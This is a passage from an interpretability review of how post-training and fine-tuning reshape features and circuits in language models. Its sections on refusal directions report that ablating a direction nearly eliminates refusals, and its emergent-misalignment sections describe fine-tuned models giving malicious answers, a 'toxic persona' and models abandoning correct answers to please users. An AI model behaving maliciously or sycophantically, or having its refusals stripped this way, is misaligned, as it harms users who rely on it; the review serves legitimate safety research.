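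The two models' profiles correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so the base model's profile accounts for about 69% and 45% of the variation in the finished model's, respectively. After post-training, readings were higher for brooding, reflective, vulnerable and gloomy, and lower for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic and spiteful. The replies changed similarly. In response to extravagant praise, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the finished model wrote that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

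The shifts on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with the shifts on challenging ones. So post-training made much the same change on both kinds of prompt, though somewhat larger on the challenging ones, rather than mainly teaching the model to react more gloomily to bad news.

A shift this uniform is hard to interpret. Suppose post-training added one fixed vector d to the activation at that colon, whatever the prompt. The reading for each emotion would then change by about the same amount on every prompt, roughly in proportion to vₑ · d, and the two sets of shifts would correlate almost perfectly, whatever d represented. The vector could be a combination of existing emotion features that fire more or less strongly, or a single new direction, say for "a careful AI is about to speak", that happens to overlap with brooding and point away from playful. Having 171 readings doesn't help much in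 telling these apart, because similar emotions have similar vectors and tend to rise and fall together.

Zhao and colleagues found something like a fixed shift in an OLMo 2 model after SFT. The distance between the base and tuned models' average activations stayed below 1 in most layers and rose above 12 in the last five. Their similarity score subtracts the averages first, so it can't detect such a shift. In Claude, the changes in the emotion readings also grew toward the later layers.

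The comparison also assumes that the emotion directions did not move during post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues state this assumption but did not check it, and they used the same vectors on both models. Because the vectors come from the finished model, an emotion whose direction turned during post-training would read lower in the base model and seem to have grown stronger. If all the directions had turned by the same angle, the base readings would all shrink by the same proportion and the profiles would still correlate perfectly. Turning by different angles would lower the correlation, so it could explain some of the drop to 0.67.

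Sofroniew and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the results make sense and that other work on the same model found its representations to be stable. Recomputing the vectors from the base model's activations on the same stories would be a stronger check. Anthropic states flatly in its summary that the model inherits emotion vectors from pre-training and that post-training shapes how they activate. That is probably right, since the base model's readings resemble the finished model's, but the study assumed part of this claim rather than testing it.

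The steering experiments show that emotion vectors affect the trained assistant's behavior, but they don't show that the shift at the colon causes the gloomier replies. To show that, researchers would have to subtract the shift from the trained assistant, or add it to the base model, and see whether the replies change accordingly.

### Truth, knowledge and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did recompute the directions in each model. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with an SFT-only version and the final Instruct version, and ran most of the same tests on Mistral 7B.

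To find a direction for truth, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The directions from the three Llama models were very similar. When used as a probe on the Instruct model, the base model's direction was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own, depending on the dataset. Adding the base direction to the Instruct model's activations also flipped its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding its own direction did. This is good evidence for premise 2, and it makes the assumption in the emotion study more plausible, though truth is only one concept.

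The results for factual knowledge are more mixed. Du and colleagues patched activations from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a run on the same statement about Seattle, and recorded which layers and tokens pushed the answer toward "TRUE". The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. (They first set everything in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps compare only the most influential locations.)

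They then patched activations between models. Those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-trained models can evidently still use the old representations, but they also produce something that the base model's later layers can't use. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training develops new representations of knowledge. Rotated directions would explain the result equally well if the later layers had learned to use both the old directions and the new ones. Either way, making old features fire more or less strongly would not easily produce this asymmetry on its own.

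Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with base models. These last-layer neurons make next-token probabilities more or less even without changing their order. The ten neurons that best fit this description are mostly the same before and after post-training and have similar weights, so they infer that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But this comparison covers the neurons' weights, not their activations. The same neurons could fire more or less strongly after post-training, as the reweighting view would lead us to expect.

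### Refusal

Du and colleagues found the largest difference in refusal. They computed a refusal direction in each model by the usual subtraction of harmless from harmful requests. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then removed a direction while the model read harmful requests, or added it while the model read harmless ones, and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't":

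| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | – | 59% | – |
| SFT only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The last row supports this, since the Instruct model hardly responds to the base direction. However, removing the base direction from the base model itself only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%, so it is a poor estimate of what makes that model refuse. The base model complies with most harmful requests, so its activations on harmful and harmless requests will differ mainly because the topics differ. The subtraction may therefore have picked out a direction for harmful topics, and the low cosine similarity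 may come from comparing two different features.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that the base models it tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. A steering vector taken from a chat model could either produce or prevent refusals in its base model. The paper concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

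This fits Galichin and colleagues' finding that a base model's dictionary contains latents that control refusal in the chat model but mostly respond to other things. In both cases, the base model's later layers can already respond to a direction, and chat training mainly changes which requests activate it.

The older LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. Its pre-training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas newer base models may have trained on many examples of chatbots refusing requests. If so, pre-training formed the refusal feature in Qwen and Gemma, as premise 1 requires, but only because the data included text generated by other models that had already been post-trained.

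However, chatbot text in the training data can't explain all refusal in base models. A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, which was also trained on older data, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. Many of these refusals were "incompetent", but the prompt produced them without any fine-tuning.

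### The Assistant as a region of persona space

The changes in emotions and refusals are part of a larger change, in which post-training turns a model that could continue any text into one that usually speaks as a particular character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character sits among others. They had three chat models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations over the replies for each role. A role could yield two vectors, one from replies that fully adopted it and one from those that only partly did, giving 377 to 463 vectors per model. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variance among these vectors.

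The most important dimension runs from bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant is almost at the professional end of this dimension and near the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles.

When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chat model's role-play, its activations had nearly the same main dimensions as the chat model's. Some similarity is expected, because both models processed the same texts and any competent language model has to distinguish a bard's prose from a consultant's. The steering results are better evidence. Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base models' activations while those models completed openings such as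 "My job is to". The completions shifted toward therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and away from religious purposes.

The base models' later layers therefore already respond to the direction, but there it represents helpful humans rather than an AI. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training adds the association with being an AI. Post-training could do this by making the existing direction fire in a new setting, by changing how later layers use it, or by building a separate "AI" feature that fires alongside it. The steering experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Persona space also explains only 19–34% of the variance in activations during ordinary chats, so post-training could have changed much outside it.

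The strength of the projection onto this axis affects the model's behavior. In conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature, the projection drifts away from the Assistant end, where harmful replies are more common. Keeping the projection above a fixed minimum reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such directions in checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models are not trained to follow a system prompt, so the researchers had the model continue descriptions of a character named Alex who did or did not have the trait, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Checkpoints from the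 first 0.22% of pre-training already yielded working persona vectors. Vectors from pre-training checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". The claim about pre-training needs qualifying, because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training. That is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but still an angle of more than 70 degrees. Later vectors also steered the chat model more strongly. In a second model, Apertus 8B, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training barely affected the chat version.

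Steering the model toward evil or sycophancy had less effect after DPO than after SFT, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little more. "Volume" is a misleading word for this difference, because the experimenter sets the volume in steering, here as a fixed fraction of the average activation length. Since the same push had a smaller effect, the later layers must be responding differently. This suggests either that these layers now read the feature differently or that some other feature, such as refusal, now counteracts the push.

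### Emergent misalignment

In these examples, a long post-training process changed many things at once. Emergent misalignment is easier to study because brief, narrow training changes behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

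In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour.

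They call the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. In pre-training documents, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The increase in this latent's activation alone distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

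Of these cases, this one is the best evidence for reweighting. The latent fired on recognisable texts before the narrow training, and the original model responded when researchers added the latent's direction, so the model already used it in both senses. It now fires on innocent questions, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. The firing condition seems to have changed here too, although an average over 44 questions can't rule out that the latent was already weakly active on them.

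Wang and colleagues also suggest why training would take this route. A model learning to give bad advice about cars can lower its loss on every example by raising the activation of a feature for people who give bad advice, but that feature also affects what the model writes about money, politics and other subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes the term "gateway features" for directions like this, which can bring out a broad range of behaviour that the weights already encode. *Persona vectors* similarly found that directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate could be used to predict and control changes in personality.

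Two further results fit this explanation. First, misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so it seems more likely to strengthen a character the model already has than to define a new one. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in some of these models' reasoning. Second, the misalignment was easy to reverse. A misaligned GPT-4o behaved almost normally again after 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step.

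The toxic persona latent was more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misbehaviour did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A feature can therefore fire more strongly with no visible effect on behaviour until the increase passes some threshold.

Wang and colleagues used a fixed dictionary, so they also could not have found a new direction. No single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour that any of the fine-tuned models showed. GPT-4o had already been post-trained as an assistant, so the experiment shows that the persona existed before the narrow fine-tuning, but not that it existed before post-training.

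### How much of the misbehaviour runs through old directions

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, came closest to the two-sided test that premise 3 calls for. Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning by running the model on the same response twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects who the speaker is supposed to be. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and obtained a four-dimensional subspace for each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

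Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations, or added them, at different stages:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions removed only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer than without removal |
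| Persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

The last row shows that adding the old directions is enough to produce the behaviour without changing the weights. The amount added to reach 45.4% may not match the change that fine-tuning makes, but smaller amounts also worked, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

It is less clear whether the old directions are necessary. Removing them during training prevented misalignment completely, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing them after training is a more relevant test of premise 3, and almost two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained. Either the finished model also uses other directions, or the intervention was too weak to undo the whole change.

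In another of Nadaf's experiments, preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights in ways that write along the persona directions made almost no difference to misalignment, which was 26.6% instead of 26.7%. We would expect this if fine-tuning leaves the parts of the network that write along those directions as they are and changes the inputs that activate them. The result is only suggestive, because the misbehaviour could also have arisen through another mechanism.

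Separately trained models change in similar ways. Nadaf compared three versions of the Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. The shifts in their activations scored 0.90 on a measure of shared direction, against 0.11 for random adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution in three misaligned versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version, and activations from one version could partly replace those in another. But this agreement doesn't show that a feature existed before the harmful training, because models that start from the same weights might also build the same new feature. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the subspace from the model before the harmful training. That model was not the base model,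 however, so Qwen's own post-training may have partly shaped the subspace.

All of Nadaf's results come from one model, and Nadaf cites a study in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in other open models. Nadaf also reviews other researchers' attempts to block existing features during fine-tuning. In one, a penalty on the latents associated with misalignment worked at first, but the misbehaviour returned during the second pass through the data. In another, a penalty on trait directions failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Making an existing persona fire more often seems to be the easiest way for a model to fit bad examples, but fine-tuning can find other ways to fit them if that one is blocked.

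## What supervised training on a task does to circuits

A feature affects a model's output only if later components read it, so researchers also compare the computations that connect features. A circuit is the set of components, usually attention heads and MLP layers, that carries out one such computation, together with the connections between them. Two components are connected by an edge when one adds something to the residual stream that the other later reads. Feature-level studies such as Chopra's examine which latents fire differently after supervised training, while circuit studies test whether the fine-tuned model still uses the same circuit for the task.

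Most circuit methods measure how much a component or edge affects the output, not what it carries. So they often can't distinguish a new connection that carries an old feature, which would be a changed readout, from one that carries a feature built by fine-tuning.

### A small change on top of an old ability

The cleanest experiments use tiny models whose abilities the researchers chose. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds. One is built with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The other is a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings from a formal grammar to do tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs in the last 40 positions of a string.

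Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned models that could count the letter *a* to count *b* instead. In some of the training data, they planted a shortcut by giving every string exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get these strings right by counting the *a*s as before and adding 1. If the base model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model would compute g(f(x)), where g is "add 1". Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised g a wrapper.

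After this training, models that had rarely counted *b*s before did badly at counting *a*s, but the old ability was still there. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored it and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons whose removal they expected to help the old task most. Linear probes could also still read the number of *a*s from the layers' outputs in most of the fine-tuned models. The probes were noticeably less accurate only when the learning rate was higher and the model had hardly ever counted *b*s in pre-training.

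The speed of relearning is more mixed evidence for a wrapper, and weaker than the pruning result. Models that had often counted *b*s in pre-training could count *a*s again after 100 to 1,000 steps of further training. Models that had counted *b*s in only one of every thousand counting examples needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count *b*s but never *a*s needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The wrapper explanation is meant for the models that had rarely counted *b*s, since they relied on the shortcut, but they relearned only about a third faster than the comparison model.

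Changing the prompt could also restore the old ability. In one experiment, pre-training included three symbols that all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. After fine-tuning, the model no longer counted *a*s when given that symbol, but it still counted them perfectly when given either of the others, provided that *b*s had been common enough in pre-training. Fine-tuning had changed when the model used the ability, and the other symbols got around that change much as a jailbreak prompt can get around a chat model's refusals.

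Jain and colleagues checked their conclusions on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, even when prompted for one. In one version, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, it rose back to 56%. A control model whose pre-training data contained no twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same 30 steps, though it caught up by step 3,000.

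These experiments are good evidence that old abilities survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning builds nothing new, because adding 1 to an existing count requires so little new computation. The compiled model kept attending to the *a*s when the shortcut was available, but its attention pattern changed when Jain and colleagues removed the shortcut and used a higher learning rate. Fine-tuning could therefore leave a computation in place or alter it, depending partly on whether the old computation could be made to give the right answers.

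### The same heads track objects before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. The models had to track which object was in each of seven boxes. Given "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on, then "Box F contains the", the model should answer "apple". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two of the fine-tuned models reached 82%, although they had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, which has nothing to do with boxes.

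To find the circuit in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signal on one path at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They ended up with 72 attention heads in four groups:

- 5 Structure Readers collect information at the earlier mention of the box's label.
- 20 Position Detectors work out where in the list the right object is.
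- 7 Position Transmitters carry this position to the last token.
- 40 Value Fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy its name.

Patching shows that the circuit passes along a position, rather than the label or the object. Suppose one prompt contains a question about the third box in its list, and a second prompt, with different boxes and objects, contains a question about the first box in its own list. Copying the position heads' outputs from the first run into the second makes the model name the third object in the second list.

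Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
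| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero, so the old circuit clearly still works. But the 89% recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points, of which the old heads alone account for 7 and the other 9 depend on other heads.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat-7B's own circuit, they found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 when counted group by group. They describe the new circuit as roughly a superset of the old one and found that the heads in each group still do the same job. Their method ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, and the new circuit is larger partly because they chose to start from the top 200 heads in Goat-7B but only the top 90 in Llama-7B, before removing those that contributed little.

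Keeping only Goat-7B's 175 heads in the *original* Llama-7B raised its accuracy from 66% to 77%, with no change to the weights. This less prominent result may be the study's strongest evidence for reweighting. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads work against the right answer. If so, silencing parts of the base model was enough to get about two-thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have improved accuracy in a different way, but the base model evidently had better mechanisms for tracking boxes than its score suggested.

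To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Replacing the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped substantially.

The Value Fetcher result is hard to interpret because these heads come last and their output is practically the answer, so copying it into Llama-7B also carries over any improvement in earlier steps. The Position Transmitter result is more informative. These heads pass on a better signal after fine-tuning, and the original Value Fetchers can use it. By contrast, when Du and colleagues studied factual statements, activations from post-trained models often did not work when copied into the base model.

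### Tasks that the base model fails

Llama-7B could already do the box-tracking task fairly well, and its fine-tuned versions weren't trained on that task, so they may not have needed a new method. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and chose tasks on which the base model does poorly. They mainly fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on each task. Fine-tuning all the weights raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%, and on continuing number sequences from 15.7% to 91.5%.

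Wang and colleagues scored every edge by how much it seemed to matter. They changed the input, for example by turning a plus into a minus, and computed

score = |(e′ − e) · ḡ|,

where e and e′ are the activations on the edge before and after the change, and ḡ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to those activations at points in between. The edges in the top 5% form the circuit. They repeated this at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning and counted how many edges and how many nodes (components) entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next.

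As a share of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with LoRA, with full fine-tuning and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components.

Comparing edges with nodes gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces four of them with four others. That counts as eight changed edges and no changed nodes. Almost any disturbance would therefore affect edges more than nodes. An edge near the 5% cutoff can also leave the circuit after a tiny change in its score, and if it returns at the next checkpoint, that counts as two changes.

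There is some evidence that the layers whose edges change most are useful places to train. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers with the largest edge changes. On the addition and subtraction task, this version of LoRA reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random.

Even if we fully accept Wang and colleagues' finding, the new connections may only carry features the model had before fine-tuning. The finding would then be evidence against the claim that the circuit stays the same, but not against the broader claim that fine-tuning reweights existing features.

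### Does the choice of task explain the disagreement?

It probably explains some of the disagreement between the two studies, which is also smaller than their conclusions suggest. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of attention heads and found that most of the important ones stayed, and Wang and colleagues also found that components changed relatively little. Prakash and colleagues didn't score every edge, so they could have missed the kind of rewiring that Wang and colleagues report.

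The studies differed in more than task difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained each model on the task they tested, while Prakash and colleagues tested a by-product of training on arithmetic. They also used different models and different methods of finding circuits. A fair comparison would apply one method to easy and hard tasks in the same model.

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained only a fifth of the weights in Mistral-7B and compared different ways of choosing that fifth. On arithmetic, choosing the weights that mattered most in the base model gave 55.8% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for a random choice. Choosing them after fine-tuning on 1% of the data gave 87.2%. Their own method, which estimates which weights will matter after training, gave 98.8%. The base model became a much poorer guide to which weights to train as the problems grew to seven digits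 or six steps.

This fits the idea that harder tasks require larger changes to the circuit. But accuracy here also depends on the training settings. Training all the weights, which include every useful one, gave only 15.7% under the same settings. The best weights to train may also differ from the ones the finished model relies on most.

We also need to know how much two circuits would differ without any fine-tuning. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline. It studied how a number in the prompt pulls a model's answer toward it, and compared the top 5% of edges in the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen and a Llama model. The two versions of each model shared 64–66% of these edges, while the circuits for low and high numbers within the same model shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the list of edges only slightly more than switching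 from low to high numbers did.

Fine-tuning can make a circuit larger or smaller. Prakash and colleagues found a larger circuit after fine-tuning, while *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on short-answer tasks roughly halved the size of the circuit that its search returned. The different tasks may explain this, but the studies also used different rules for deciding which parts to keep in the circuit.

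A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model needs a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through pre-training. Near the end, a circuit made of the top 10% of components for one multiple-choice task was no more essential than a random set of the same size. Another task required the model to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. The circuit for that task scored 50–70% on a measure of necessity until the end of the main training run, but only 9–13% after a short final stage on curated text, a form of mid-training. A relatively small amount of selected data can therefore change how much a model depends on a circuit.

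### Old heads that respond in a new format

Supervised training often doesn't need to teach a model a new skill. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user adds something like "I think the answer is B." In three instruction-tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

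Gupta and colleagues found that most base models already follow such hints when they read the question as plain text, though people often blame this behaviour on training to please users. Fine-tuning seems to add the behaviour in the chat format because most of the base models rarely answer correctly there, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In a plain-text comparison, fine-tuned models followed hints significantly less often than their base models in four of six families.

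Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in the chat format. It followed them at least as often as the SFT version of Tulu 3, which started from the same base and trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads they had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama undid 54–73% of the changed answers, so these existing heads had evidently become active in a new setting.

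Gupta and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had changed the heads themselves. They copied the base model's query weights (which determine what a head looks for) and output weights (which determine what it writes) into the instruction-tuned models, and this barely changed how often the models gave in. The test covers only some of the weights, but it suggests that the important change is elsewhere. A copied head still reads whatever the rest of the fine-tuned model writes to the residual stream. Adding the average difference between the SFT and base activations at layer 12 to the base model made it give in about as often as the SFT model. So a change in earlier layers can make old heads behave differently, though we don't know whether that change uses an old direction or a new one.

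### Crossing early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) examined the opposite case, in which the late layers have changed, and asked whether the new late layers work on the output of the old early layers or need the new early layers as well.

Zhou cuts a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same layer, usually about 60% of the way through, and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Both models first continue the same prompt until they disagree about the next token. Let t⁺ be the fine-tuned model's choice at that point and t⁻ the base model's. Each combination gets the score

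Y(early, late) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻),

where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The effect of replacing the late layers is then

Δ(base) = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base) after the old early layers, and

Δ(tuned) = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base) after the new early layers.

The interaction is the difference between the two:

C = Δ(tuned) − Δ(base).

If C is near zero, the new late layers have about the same effect whichever early layers come before them. If C is positive, they have more effect after the new ones. A negative C means that they have less, perhaps because the early and late changes partly do the same work. We can also rearrange the four terms to get

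C = [Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(base, tuned)] − [Y(tuned, base) − Y(base, base)],

which is how much more the new early layers contribute when new late layers follow them. A positive C therefore shows that the two changes work better together, but not that one depends on the other in one direction only.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, is the clearest case of a change in the late layers that works without the changes in the early layers. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the logit of the fine-tuned model's token relative to the base model's token by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers, and by 3.28 when they followed its own. An increase of 3.43 multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by about 31. The base model's early layers evidently supply everything that the changed late layers need.

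We would expect this from a wrapper in the late layers. But it doesn't rule out new features there, because the late layers could compute a new feature from old ones and C would still be near zero.

General instruction tuning gave a different result. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and C was positive in all five. On average, the new late layers added 2.44 logits after the new early layers but 0.76, less than a third as much, after the old ones, so C was +1.68.

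The new late layers changed the model's top choice almost as often after the old early layers (49% of cases) as after the new ones (53%). But they made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in only 22% of cases after the old early layers, compared with 51% after the new ones. Their ability to produce that token evidently depends on the input they get from the early layers.

A single rotation of the whole space during fine-tuning doesn't explain the result. Such a rotation could leave the late layers of one model mismatched with the output of the other, but when Zhou fitted a rotation to align the two models, C hardly changed (1.609 before and 1.615 after). Separate features could still have turned by different amounts. The result also doesn't depend on one particular cut, since C stayed positive at every cut from 40% of the depth to the last layer.

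### Different descendants of one model

Zhou then compared several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 general prompts:

| Further training | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Continued pre-training on code | 0.00 |
| Continued pre-training on biomedical text | +0.02 |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | +0.46 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3, another assistant | +1.65 |
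| Tulu 3, after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final version | +2.20 |

A distilled reasoning model scored +1.39. The two continued pre-training runs were fairly small, but they improved predictions on held-out text of the kind they trained on by almost 5%. Evidently, further training does not always produce a large interaction. The choice of prompts also matters, because C rose to +0.28 for the biomedical model on biomedical prompts.

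In the Tulu series, each version starts from the one before. C rose by 1.27 logits between the SFT and DPO versions and by another 0.47 in the final version, after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The interaction therefore accumulated across the stages, but these results don't identify which property of each stage caused it. The stages differ in their data and in how much training came before, as well as in training method. Zhou also finds the first disagreement with the base model separately for each version, so the scores don't all come from the same tokens. For these reasons, the increase after DPO doesn't establish that preference optimisation ties early and late layers together more than supervised training does.

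### The same answers with an invented code

Zhou's most informative experiment varied only how the prompt indicated the output format. Zhou fine-tuned the base models of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or with the answer reversed. One set of models was trained with ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other with invented codes such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same format. The problems, answers and amount of training were identical, and every model used the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

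With three training runs for each kind of cue, the interaction looked like this:

| Base model | C with ordinary instructions | C with invented codes | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8, +0.4, +1.6 | +3.9, +9.9, +5.7 | +5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5, −6.2, −3.8 | −2.5, −2.5, +2.9 | +4.18 |

C rose in all six pairs of runs. Models that give the same answers can therefore divide computation between early and late layers quite differently, and what they have to learn about the prompt affects that division. The size of the increase is less certain. Zhou replaced the original comparison tokens during the analysis because they usually differed between the two kinds of prompt. When Zhou scored only the correct token, the increase for Qwen fell to 2.15 logits (95% interval 0.06 to 5.05).

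Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already activates a representation of the format in the base model, so the late layers can learn to use it. The base model has not learned what "::DAX::" stands for, so fine-tuning has to create that association. The increase in C suggests that this happens partly in the early layers.

The early layers might make an old "answer in JSON" feature fire on the code, or they might write along a new direction that the late layers learn to read. The signs in the table hint that the two models differ in which they do. In Qwen, the new early layers helped more with the new late layers, as we would expect if the late layers had learned to use something the old ones could not. In two of the three Llama runs, they helped more with the old late layers, which better fits the code becoming a new trigger for an old feature.

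C alone can't settle this, because it also depends on how much the late layers can do on their own. A more direct test would be to fit a probe on the base model to distinguish ordinary requests for JSON from requests for other formats, then apply it to the fine-tuned model as it processes "::DAX::". If the probe classified the code as a request for JSON, and steering along the probe's direction made the base model write JSON, fine-tuning would probably have attached a new trigger to an existing feature.

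## What preference optimisation changes inside a model

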